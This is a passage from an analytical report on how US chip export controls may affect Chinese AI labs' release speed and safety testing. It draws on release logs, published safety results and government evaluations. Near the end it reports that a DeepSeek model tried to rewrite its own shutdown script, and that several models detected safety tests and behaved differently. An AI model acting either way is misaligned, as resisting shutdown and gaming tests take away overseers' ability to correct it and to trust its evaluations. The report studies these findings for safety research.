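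Nvidia has repeatedly designed new chips to stay within US export limits. After BIS restricted the A100 and H100 in 2022, Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China by slowing the connection between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. BIS restricted those a year later, and Nvidia then released the H20. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) covers these events up to September 2025.

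The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps an earlier tightening of end-user controls on hold. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts renting chips in foreign data centers.

| Date | Change | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts the A100, the H100 and chipmaking equipment | Tighter | Congressional Research Service |
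| October 2023 | BIS extends the limits to the A800 and H800 | Tighter | Congressional Research Service |
| December 2024 | BIS restricts high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and puts 140 more entities on its list of restricted buyers | Tighter | Congressional Research Service |
| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, and drops it in May | None, since BIS never enforced it | Bureau of Industry and Security |
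| Spring 2025 | BIS requires a license for the H20 | Tighter | Congressional Research Service |
| July–August 2025 | BIS allows H20 sales in return for 15% of the proceeds | Looser | Congressional Research Service |
| September 2025 | BIS extends its restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, then suspends the change in November, now until January 10, 2027 | Tighter for about six weeks | Bureau of Industry and Security |
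| January 2026 | BIS moves the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review | Looser | Federal Register |
| June 2026 | The Commerce Department bars foreigners from two Anthropic models, then reverses the decision | Tighter for a short time, for models only | Graylin and Rosenwasser |
| November 2026 | BIS requires licenses for foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies, and for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Tighter | Bureau of Industry and Security |

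The November 2026 rule applies to data centers that give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold in BIS's unit of chip performance, which works out to roughly 760 H200 chips. That is far below the 81,000 H100 equivalents that Cottier and Bye estimate for Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, so the rule should affect most serious training by Chinese companies abroad.

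### What spoils the experiments

Companies usually anticipate new export controls. The October 2022 restrictions first became public on September 1, according to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* both described the November 2026 rule while officials were still preparing it. The Congressional Research Service warns that such signals let Chinese companies stockpile. It adds that terms China set in a 2020 antitrust review may help them, because Nvidia has to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its chips. If labs react before a rule appears, a before-and-after comparison will understate their reaction, because the "before" period already includes part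 of it. Morrison Foerster writes that companies generally expected some parts of the November 2026 rule but not others, and the unexpected parts are better for measuring how labs react.

An export rule may also change less than its text suggests. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports SemiAnalysis's estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If a tighter rule mainly moves purchases to smugglers, the gap hardly widens, and steady testing afterwards is weak evidence of what a wider gap would do. Beijing has also weakened the effect of looser rules. China's internet regulator raised security concerns about the H20 in the same month that the US granted a license for it, and Beijing later discouraged labs from buying the H200.

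Chips take a long time to affect models because a lab has to install them, train on them and finish the model. Labs also keep using old chips after new sales stop. DeepSeek used H800s, and its R1 model startled investors in January 2025, more than a year after BIS had restricted that chip. Early 2024 was therefore too soon to look for the effects of the 2023 tightening in new models. By the time the effects appear, another rule has usually followed.

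Other things change at the same time as export controls. OpenAI launched ChatGPT the month after the first controls, and Stanford HAI describes the two as a double shock to Chinese developers, who then scrambled to release their own models. The dates alone don't show how much of that hurry came from the controls. Beijing also responds with policies that affect labs directly. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* finds that the controls clearly sped up Beijing's push for chip self-reliance.

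In November 2026, trade relations and chip policy moved in opposite directions. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China extended that suspension by two months on November 9. The US extension of the affiliates suspension took effect the same day, and the remote-access rule followed ten days later. In the race models, better relations should make a laggard more careful, while a threat to shut it out could make it less careful. If testing stays the same this winter, the two effects may have canceled out, or neither may exist.

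The timing of a drop in testing can still help separate two of the explanations. A state that is behind gambles when waiting looks hopeless, and waiting can start to look hopeless on the day tighter chip restrictions are announced, long before the state runs short of chips. A chip shortage affects testing only once it begins. So a drop within weeks of the announcement suggests a reaction to the news, and a drop a year later suggests scarcity.

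The November 2026 rule gives analysts a chance to look for this. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027 to get a license or cut off access. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or canceled since the rule appeared, and expects that Chinese labs may move training back to China. An analyst who records now how long each lab tests, and on what, will have a baseline for comparison in the spring.

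### Use other trailing developers as a control group

Comparing Chinese labs with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can't separate the effect of country from the effect of being behind, because those three companies are both American and ahead. A developer with a weaker model has its own reasons to hurry and may see less danger in what it releases. This is also true of American companies that trail the leading three, though their country leads. If they launch as fast and test as little as Chinese labs at a similar distance from the frontier, then being a trailing company explains the behavior without any reference to China's position as a country.

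European developers such as France's Mistral provide another useful comparison. Their countries are also behind the United States, but those countries aren't its military rivals and can buy its chips. In Stafford and colleagues' terms, they have little enmity toward the leader. If precautions fell in China after a new chip rule but not in Europe, that would suggest the cause was the rivalry or the controls themselves.

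Suppose that over the same two years, Chinese labs cut their testing by 20 days, American companies that were behind cut theirs by 15, and European ones by 14. We would not need geopolitics to explain most of the Chinese cut.

The control group contains few companies, so one unusual lab can dominate the average. Trailing American companies may have plenty of chips and a rich parent company, which would make them a poor match for a Chinese lab that is short of both. European developers have to follow the EU's AI Act, whose testing requirements could keep their precautions up whatever their rivals do. It is best to match individual labs by size, computing power and type of release, and to check whether the conclusion holds without any single company.

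### What makes an indicator useful

A good indicator of recklessness is hard to account for with the ordinary explanations. Five tests help to find such an indicator, and each rules out different ordinary explanations.

1. **It moves with the gap.** The indicator should change when the gap, or the laggard's hope of closing it, changes. A habit or a rule about content would stay as it was. The change need not go in one direction, since the race models disagree about where along the gap the danger peaks.
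2. **It costs safety and buys time.** Copying a known method saves time at no cost to safety. Keeping test results private saves almost no time. Canceling a month of hacking tests does both.
3. **It departs from the actor's own earlier practice.** A lab whose tests were always short has made no new trade. The same problem limits published grades of companies' safety, unless the grader has used the same method for several years.
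4. **It leads back to the state.** An order, a reward or a waived rule connects a shortcut to the government. Without such a link, the analyst may have found a careless company and should say no more than that.
5. **It is absent or weaker in the leader.** If American labs are making the same cut, the cause is probably common to the industry. It could also be a race that affects both sides, in which case the laggard is no more reckless than its rival.

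The share of models with published safety results is weak evidence by these tests. The 3.6% figure is a single total for almost six years, so it can't show whether the share changed, and a lab saves little time by not publishing results. A waiver that let one lab skip the security assessment China requires before launch would be much stronger evidence, especially if it were the regulator's first and came a few weeks after new chip controls.

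## Measure how fast models are trained and released

An outsider can measure a lab's speed more easily than almost anything else about it, because every launch has a date. *Release cadence* is the number of models a developer releases in a given time, or the interval between comparable ones. The time from the end of training to launch is better evidence about safety, because most testing has to happen in that period, but developers seldom disclose when training ended. An analyst can also measure how long the laggard takes to respond to the leader's releases, but must first decide what counts as a response.

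### Count flagships apart from updates

DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) lists 13 dated model updates from January 20, 2025, when the company released R1, to October 17, 2026, an average of one every 53 days. But most only changed an existing model. V3.1-Terminus fixed problems users had complained about, such as answers that mixed Chinese and English. For the July 2026 version of V4-Flash, DeepSeek kept the architecture and size and only redid the post-training.

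Here, a *flagship* is a developer's strongest general model on a newly pretrained base. A *point release* improves a base already in use, and a *variant* is a smaller, faster or specialized version. DeepSeek's R1 counts as a variant, despite its fame, because the company built it on V3. DeepSeek's two most recent flagships are therefore V3 and V4. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Unveils Flagship AI Model a Year After Breakthrough* (2026) also calls V4 a flagship.

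Z.ai's GLM-5 clearly has a new base model. It has 744 billion parameters, against 355 billion for GLM-4.5, and Z.ai trained it on more text, according to SemiAnalysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which Fortune (2026) dates to July 16, has a new architecture. American companies seldom disclose whether a new version has a new base model, so the table relies on their version numbers. Cells are blank where a date has no source.

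| Developer | Earlier flagship | Released | Later flagship | Released | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 | December 26, 2024 | V4 | April 24, 2026 | 484 days |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | about 12 months |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.5 | | GLM-5 | February 11, 2026 | |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | GPT-6 | | |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | Gemini 4 | | |

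Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, quotes benchmark scores for GPT-6 and Gemini 4 on October 23, 2026. If both models were on sale by then, OpenAI took at most 442 days between flagships and Google at most 339. Both intervals are shorter than DeepSeek's, and Google's is also shorter than Moonshot's. The sample is small, with two companies from each country, but it gives no sign that Chinese labs are producing new generations unusually fast.

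The picture changes if point releases and variants go into the same count:

| Developer | Period | Models | Average interval, all models | Interval between flagships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | January 2025 to October 2026 | 13 | 53 days | 484 days |
| Moonshot | September 2025 to October 2026 | 7 | 69 days | about 12 months |
| Z.ai | February to August 2026 | 4 | 61 days | |

Mixing updates with new flagship models makes DeepSeek look nine times as fast and can make a slowdown look like a speed-up. DeepSeek's updates came every 52 or 53 days in 2025 and every 35 days from V4 onward. But V2 was already in use when the log begins in May 2024, V3 followed about seven months later, and V4 came 16 months after V3. If V2 was new that May, the interval between flagships has more than doubled.

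Some models don't fit the categories well. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, is numbered as a point release, and Moonshot kept its architecture for the next two versions. But according to SemiAnalysis, Moonshot made it by pretraining Kimi K2 further on about 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text or images), which is a large training run. If K2.5 counts as a flagship, Moonshot's interval drops from 12 months to about six. An analyst should decide how to classify such models before looking at the result, or else give both figures.

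### Decide which date is the release date

DeepSeek released V4 as two preview models in April 2026 and the final V4-Pro 111 days later, on August 13. An analyst measuring release cadence can use either date, as long as they apply the same rule to every developer. The preview date matters more for safety, because V4's weights were already public at that point (Willison, 2026, *DeepSeek V4*).

Moonshot did the opposite with Kimi K3, starting with a hosted service. *Kimi-K3* (Moonshot AI, 2026), the model's page on the sharing site Hugging Face, showed a countdown to the release of the weights on July 27, 11 days after the service opened. Time zones can also shift a recorded release date by a day. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out when it was October 23 in the United States and early on October 24 in Beijing, and *月之暗面发布Kimi K3.1 Pro* (李, 2026) gives the Beijing date.

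Graylin and Rosenwasser say Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights on June 13, 2026, the day after Washington restricted two Anthropic models. But SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* records that Z.ai created the repository on June 16, and US government testers also use that date, so the weights probably came out four days after the restrictions. Four days is far too little time to train a model in response, but enough to bring forward the launch of a finished one.

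### Estimate when training ended

GPT-4 is a rare case in which the end of training and the release are both publicly dated. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the model finished training in August 2022. OpenAI launched it on March 14, 2023, 195 to 225 days later, depending on the day in August that training finished.

OpenAI kept adjusting the model during that time. It began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and eventually had more than 50, who looked for dangerous answers in several versions. In the launch announcement, which Willison quotes, the company said it had spent six months "iteratively aligning" the model, so "finished training" probably refers to pretraining. OpenAI ran its own adversarial tests of the launch version on March 10, four days before release. The interval is about seven months if measured from the end of pretraining, or less than a week if measured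 from the tests of the final version.

For most later models an analyst has to infer the end of training from indirect evidence:

| Evidence | What it dates | How far off it can be |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge cutoff, the date of the newest training data | A point before pretraining ended | Months |
| Repository timestamp | The creation of a public page | Days for the release, and no guide to training |
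| Date in a model's name | At DeepSeek, the release | No guide to training |
| Technical report | The amount of training, and so roughly its length | Weeks to months, if the number of chips is unknown |
| Chinese filing date | A time when some version was ready for review | Months, if the developer has changed the model since |
| Developer's statement that two models share a base | The latest date on which pretraining could have ended | Unlimited in one direction |

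Knowledge cutoffs make the time between training and launch look longer than it was. Suppose a lab stops collecting data in January, pretrains until June, post-trains until August and launches in September. Counting from the cutoff gives a gap of eight months, but the model launched three months after pretraining ended and one month after post-training ended. The one-month figure is the most useful for judging how long the lab had to test the final version.

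A technical report can narrow the estimate, because pretraining can't end until the lab has done all the computing. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, that would take about 17 days on 10,000 chips and 84 days on 2,000. Not knowing the number of chips therefore leaves the estimate uncertain by more than two months.

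When a new model uses the same base as an earlier one, the earlier model's release date gives a minimum for the time between the end of pretraining and the new model's launch. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base as GLM-5.2, so pretraining had ended by June 16, 2026, at least 59 days before GLM-5.3's launch on August 14. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes that model as a post-trained version of K3, so its base was at least 99 days old at launch. Neither figure shows how long the company tested the final version, because both labs spent an unknown part of that time on further training.

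The date of a published test can also mislead, because a test published months after a model's release can't show how long anyone tested the model beforehand. According to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, the Chinese safety organization Concordia AI (安远AI) published its risk assessment of the August version of V4-Pro on November 25. That was 104 days after the release.

### The shortened tests at OpenAI

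The best-known report of a developer cutting its testing time is about the leader, OpenAI. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to assess its models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* contrasts six months of testing for GPT-4 with days for a newer model, o3. Some testers had less than a week, and one called the change reckless, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. These three articles and Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) all repeat the Financial Times's reporting, so they count as a single observation.

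The claim that testing time fell is credible because it has eight sources, but how far it fell is less certain. GPT-4's six months included work on the model itself, and o3's testers could reuse methods from earlier models. In OpenAI's own results, o3 gave safe answers to 97% of a standard set of attempts to get around its safeguards, the same share as its predecessor o1. That is mildly reassuring about known attacks, but a lab can run such a set quickly, and it does little to replace weeks of experts looking for problems nobody has thought of.

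The Decoder names Meta, Google and xAI, all American companies, as the competitors OpenAI wanted to keep up with. So domestic competition apparently led a company in the leading state to cut its testing deeply. If a Chinese lab made a similar cut, we would need more evidence to attribute it to China being behind.

Comparable figures for later models are scarce. DeepSeek's log lists 13 model launches since the start of 2025 but doesn't say when training ended for any of them. An outsider can tell how often DeepSeek releases models, but not whether it now spends more or less time checking them.

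### Time the laggard's reply

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on April 23, and DeepSeek released V4 on April 24. V4 could be read as a response to OpenAI, to Moonshot or to neither. Training a flagship model takes longer than four days, so at most DeepSeek chose when to launch a model it already had. ByteDance and Tencent were also releasing new products at the time, according to CnTechPost's *Moonshot releases and open-sources latest model Kimi K2.6* (2026).

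Launches will often fall close together by chance. If rival labs release 40 models a year on random days, a release has a 54% chance of coming within a week after one of them. An analyst who counts every such release as a reply will see a race even if the dates are random. A better method is to list the leader's major releases first, then check whether the laggard's launches come soon after them more often than expected from its overall pace.

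The time the trailing state takes to match the leader's performance is more informative, but it depends on the test. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the model, released in June 2026, had similar overall ability to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a delay of about six months. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a delay of about four months. CAISI gives only the months of the American releases, so each figure could be off by a couple of weeks even if the models are matched perfectly.

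Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, which would make the delay shorter. CAISI disagreed, finding it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on an unpublished test that involves rewriting programs in another language. On that test, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. On a well-known set of science questions, they scored 91.4% and 90.9%, which is well within the margin of error, so that test shows no delay. The unpublished test is probably the better guide, because a developer can't train for tasks it hasn't seen.

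Release dates also leave out models that labs haven't released. When GLM-5.2 came out, the US government was still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. When the leader holds a model back, the state that is behind looks closer than it is. The gap can also look wider than it is if the state that is behind has unreleased models. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, told Axios that China may well have very good models it hasn't released.

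A shorter delay before the laggard matches the leader's models is poor evidence that the laggard is cutting corners on safety. The laggard may have sped up, the leader may have waited, or the test may have become too easy to tell their models apart.

### Why a shorter cycle can be innocent

Better tools can save weeks without reducing testing. Z.ai reports that improvements to its systems made one kind of post-training more than 2.3 times as fast. At that rate, a 60-day run would take about 26 days. Moonshot likewise describes reworking its post-training software before K3.1 Pro. Labs also borrow from one another. The text-processing part of Kimi K2.5 uses DeepSeek's V3 design, which saved Moonshot some of the work of developing its own. This fits the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's description of how open publication helps Chinese labs improve their models faster.

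AI systems now do some of the development work themselves. Fortune reports that in mid-August 2026, OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Some teams had stopped holding sessions to help colleagues with technical problems because AI agents handled much of that work. But people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. If testing depends more on specialists than development does, it may speed up less and should then take up a larger share of the cycle, so a lab where that share shrinks should be able to explain why.

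Money also affects when companies release models. On July 20, 2026, four days after K3's launch, the newspaper that published 李's report ran a story on Moonshot's push to list shares in Hong Kong. Z.ai listed there on January 8, launched GLM-5 about five weeks later and has announced plans for a second listing in Shanghai. These dates are consistent with both companies timing their launches for investors, but don't prove that they did.

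Many short intervals between releases reflect small updates (point releases), but a small update can make a model much more dangerous. Z.ai changed only the post-training between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, yet by its own figures the score on ExploitBench, which tests how well a model turns software flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4 to 54.4. The company's *GLM-5.3* page says that hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected". An analyst should leave point releases out when counting model generations but include them when asking whether a lab tested enough.

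### Compare testing time with the rest of the cycle

The pattern that would count for more is testing time shrinking faster than the rest of the cycle while the models become more capable. In this invented example, two labs start with the same schedule:

| | Testing | Everything else | Whole cycle | Testing as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both labs at first | 40 days | 160 days | 200 days | 20% |
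| Lab A later | 20 days | 80 days | 100 days | 20% |
| Lab B later | 10 days | 140 days | 150 days | 7% |

Lab A now releases models twice as often, but it sped up every stage equally, as a lab with better tools might. Lab B's cycle is only a quarter shorter, while its testing time has fallen by three-quarters. Anyone watching only launch dates would worry more about Lab A. Better tools could explain the drop in Lab B's testing time only if they helped testing far more than training. If Lab B's models are also much better at hacking than before, it has less time to look for more serious problems.

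The number of days a lab spends on testing is an imperfect measure of how much testing it does. Automation may let a lab run tests in one night that used to take a week, and testing often overlaps with post-training, as it did for GPT-4. It helps to also record the number of test runs, the hours specialists spent and whether they tested the version the lab released.

The reported change at OpenAI is close to this pattern. Testing time reportedly fell from six months to under a week, a cut of about 96%, and nothing suggests the rest of OpenAI's work sped up by that much. GPT-5 came almost 29 months after GPT-4. The two testing periods don't cover quite the same work, so the true cut was probably smaller. The public dates for DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai don't allow even this rough comparison.

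Some of the evidence points toward more caution. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights on launch day, but it planned to wait two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3's to allow for additional safety evaluation, according to TechNode (2026). A gap of that length can be routine, as Moonshot's 11 days for K3 suggest, but it was a change for Z.ai, and it came when the lab's model had become much better at hacking. A lab determined to save time would be unlikely to add this delay. In the leading state, OpenAI has paused some internal training and Anthropic has moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January, both for safety reasons, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026).

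The average time from training to release can hide long delays, because a model still waiting for release has no launch date. Suppose a lab launches four models 30 days after training and has held a fifth back for 120 days so far. The average for the launched models is 30 days, but with the fifth included it is at least 48. Leaving out unreleased models therefore makes the lab look hastier than it is, and the error grows the longer it holds a model back.

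## Check how much testing is done before release

A developer that launches a model 30 days after training ends could have tested the finished version for anywhere from zero to 30 days. The launch date doesn't show how long it actually tested, so an analyst needs evidence about the tests themselves. People use "testing" to mean four different things, some of which are much easier for outsiders to see than others.

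| Question | Where an outsider can look | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer run safety tests? | Staff, outside testers and leaked documents | A developer may test and say nothing |
| Did it publish the results? | Technical reports and model pages | It may publish only the flattering ones |
| Did the results come out by launch? | The dates of those documents | A late report may describe early tests |
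| How does the released model behave when others test it? | Reports by governments and independent labs | The answer depends on which version they test, and how |

Whether a developer ran the tests is the most important of the four for judging if it traded safety for speed, and the hardest to observe.

Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* points out that the system card for DeepSeek's V3.2, the document describing the model, doesn't mention any safety tests before release. DeepSeek may have skipped them, or run them without publishing the results. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, relays an anonymous claim that DeepSeek privately tests for dangerous abilities before each release. The essay puts the chance that DeepSeek runs state-of-the-art tests of this kind at less than one in five. DeepSeek may still run simpler tests privately,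 which would be poor safety practice but not necessarily a change from its earlier practice.

### How many Chinese releases come with results

SemiAnalysis counted published results for releases up to September 15, 2026 by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. China Economic Review gives the main totals, and *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov, 2026) adds detail on timing and content.

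| Group | Releases | Share of all releases |
|---|---|---|
| All releases reviewed | 857 | 100% |
| Published safety result for the specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| of these, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| of these, after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

Thirteen releases fall in neither main group, perhaps because a company discussed safety without giving a result for that model. Six of the 31 results also have no stated timing.

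SemiAnalysis defined safety results fairly broadly, counting any document that reported how a specific version of a model did on harmful answers, attempts to get around its restrictions, privacy, refusals or dangerous abilities. Even so, Antipov reports that only three documents covered hacking or biological risks, and that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper assessment of them. Only four of the nine results available by launch described how safely the model behaves. Among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, 93% of releases had no published result at all.

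When results came out after launch, the median delay was 42 days and the longest was 349. The developer may have finished the tests before launch and taken six weeks to write them up. But outsiders couldn't have used a late report to object to the release, and if the model was open-weight, many people would have had copies by then.

### What the count leaves open

Besides missing private tests, the count gives a small update the same weight as a flagship model. On average, the nine companies made about 95 releases each, or 17 a year. DeepSeek's change log lists only about seven model updates a year, so the count presumably includes many smaller sizes and specialized versions. A lab that tests its largest model and publishes the results scores 100% if it releases only that model, but 10% if it releases nine smaller versions alongside it without separate results.

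This probably doesn't change the overall conclusion. Suppose that only one release in ten was a flagship, and that every published safety result was for a flagship. Then about 36% of flagships would have a result, and about 10% would have one by launch. Even on these generous assumptions, most flagships would have launched without published safety results.

Smaller updates still matter, as GLM-5.3's jump in hacking ability showed. It would be fairer to count whether there is a new test result for each flagship and for any update that makes a model much better at something dangerous.

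A single total for almost six years also hides the trend. In 2021 few people expected a chatbot developer to test for hacking ability, so those early releases lower the total but are weak evidence about testing in 2026. Splitting the releases by year would help, but the latest models would then look worse than they should. A model released in early September 2026 had at most two weeks to gain a published result before the review period closed, while a model from 2024 had almost two years. An analyst can correct for this by counting only results published within a fixed time of launch, such as 30 days, and leaving out models released too late to have had that much time.

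Finally, the count covers only Chinese companies. A fair comparison would count American releases the same way, including small versions, dated updates and open-weight models. The leading American companies would probably do better, since they usually publish a safety document with a flagship model. But the better control group is again the American companies that trail them. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether 3.6% is unusually low for companies that are behind.

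### What CAISI found in GLM-5.2

Outsiders can avoid some of this by testing a model after its release, which doesn't require the developer's cooperation or, if the model is open-weight, the developer's permission. CAISI, the US government's testing center, downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. The model's developer, Z.ai, had published no results of its own on hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to attacks that take over an AI agent.

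| What CAISI tested | How | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Openly malicious hacking requests | 30 single requests, alone and with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat safeguards) | Refused most, even with a jailbreak |
| Building working attacks over many steps | 10 tasks of up to 300 turns each | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | A private set of questions, scored for compliance and detail | Answered fewer than other Chinese models tested, but far more than US models |
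| Hijacking through planted instructions | Best of 31 public attacks, hidden in emails, calendar events and documents | Never hijacked |
| Hijacking by attacks tailored to the model | Automated search for stronger attacks, repeated five times | Held out longer than other open-weight models tested, but less long than US closed ones |

These results are mixed, but better than one would expect from a lab that did no safety work. A model that has only learned to predict text doesn't refuse 30 varied requests for help with sabotage and malicious software. Z.ai probably trained the model to refuse, and probably checked that the training worked, although it published nothing about this. That gives some support to the idea that Chinese labs do more testing than they publish. However, the model may also have learned to refuse through distillation, which is training on another model's answers. If that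 other model was more cautious, Z.ai could have gained part of this behavior without testing for it.

The difference between the two hacking tests is better evidence of where Z.ai put its effort. GLM-5.2 refused when the request stated a malicious purpose, but complied when the same kind of work was presented as a technical task. Some of that compliance is defensible, because people who defend software also build attacks to see how serious a flaw is. But the difference is also what one would expect from a developer that checks single questions and answers more than long tasks. Chinese law pushes developers toward that kind of checking. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* reports that the required assessment includes a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms and a long series of sensitive questions.

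Two features of CAISI's tests make GLM-5.2 hard to compare with American models. In the safeguard tests, CAISI used the American models as the public gets them, including any separate filters that screen requests and answers, but ran GLM-5.2 without anything Z.ai may add on its own service. This is the right comparison for someone worried about misuse, because a criminal can download GLM-5.2 but not GPT-5.5. It is a less fair comparison of how carefully the two companies test, because part of the difference comes from the decision to publish the weights. CAISI also left GLM-5.2's trained-in refusals intact. Anyone with the weights can remove them, so a determined user could get at least as much help as the results show.

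Other Chinese models have done much worse. CAISI has published five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025, according to a Just Security article that treats Chinese AI as a security threat. In one of them, a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all. The Z.ai and DeepSeek models come from different dates, so some of the difference may be progress over time. But both companies work in China, under the same rules and chip controls. If one can build fairly robust refusals and the other has built almost none, China's position in the race can't be the main reason for the weak ones.

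### The shutdown test and the problem of test awareness

Concordia AI, the Chinese safety organization that assessed DeepSeek's V4-Pro in November 2026, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of runs without the provider's safeguards and in 12% of runs with them.

The 40% figure matters more for an open-weight model, because anyone who runs it on their own machines can leave out the provider's safeguards. The reliability of the difference depends on the number of runs. With 25 of each kind, the figures would mean 10 attempts against three, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 20. With 100 of each kind, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

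The finding doesn't show whether DeepSeek ran a similar test before release. If it didn't, skipping the test probably saved little time, since a test like this should take days rather than months. Fixing the behavior would take much longer, because the lab would have to retrain the model and test it again. The worrying case is therefore a lab that runs the test, sees the 40% figure and launches on schedule anyway, and that lab would look careful if judged by how many tests it ran.

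Outside tests are also less reliable if a model can detect them, because it may then behave better than it would in real use. Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore, adapted an Anthropic test that puts models in fictional scenarios where their goals or continued operation are threatened. Several Chinese models detected the test and changed their behavior, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on the lab's measure of this awareness, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. DeepSeek's V4 Pro's reasoning described the scenario as probably fictional. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that this awareness rose in Chinese models within a few months from almost nothing to nearly the level of American models.

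That rise makes trends especially hard to track. If a Chinese lab halved its safety work while its models got better at recognizing tests, their scores on a shutdown test could stay level or even improve, and an analyst would miss the cut. The problem is smaller for tests of knowledge and skill and for tests of whether safeguards block a plain request, although a model that recognizes signs of a test may refuse such requests more readily too.

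### What China's own evaluators publish

CAISI is part of the leading state's government, so its account is worth checking against Chinese sources. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute affiliated with the Chinese state, evaluates models for safety and security every quarter. In late 2024, CAICT tested nine models that handle images as well as text and seven language models against several kinds of attack, according to ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, a newsletter post on Chinese safety benchmarks.

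In July 2025 CAICT, a Chinese state institute, released evaluations of 15 Chinese models, two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba and four from Zhipu (now called Z.ai). ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. A government that wanted its labs to hurry and ignore the dangers would have little reason to let a state institute publish medium or high risk ratings for 11 of the 15 models.

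CAICT's results are less useful for tracking any one lab. CAICT leaves model names out of most of its reported results, so an outsider can't tell whether the two high-risk models came from the same company, or whether a company did better the next time. The sample also has the same weakness as SemiAnalysis's count, because Alibaba supplied nine of the 15 models and its models largely determine the overall results.

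In its earlier post, ChinAI concluded that the scope of CAICT's benchmark had shrunk over time, with much of the attention going to hallucinations, the false statements that models make up. It later withdrew this conclusion because it had missed CAICT's detailed assessments of models that write code. Even an attentive reader of Chinese sources can miss tests that exist, so "no disclosure found" should be treated with caution, especially for documents in Chinese or on a regulator's website.

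Another Chinese benchmark, SuperCLUE-Safety, does seem to have stalled. By the middle of 2025 its page hadn't gained a new batch of models since January 2024, although its makers kept updating their other benchmarks about weekly. The last batch came three months after the United States extended its chip controls to the A800 and H800, but that timing doesn't show that the controls led Chinese developers to trade safety for speed. The makers of a benchmark aren't racing to release a model, and they may have lost interest or found that nobody would pay for it.

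Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that Chinese authorities began work on a new safety benchmark in July 2026. The benchmark deals with concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations, so it may add little testing for hacking or loss of control. Still, it is slight evidence against the idea that Beijing wants less testing in order to catch up.

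### Compare companies in several countries

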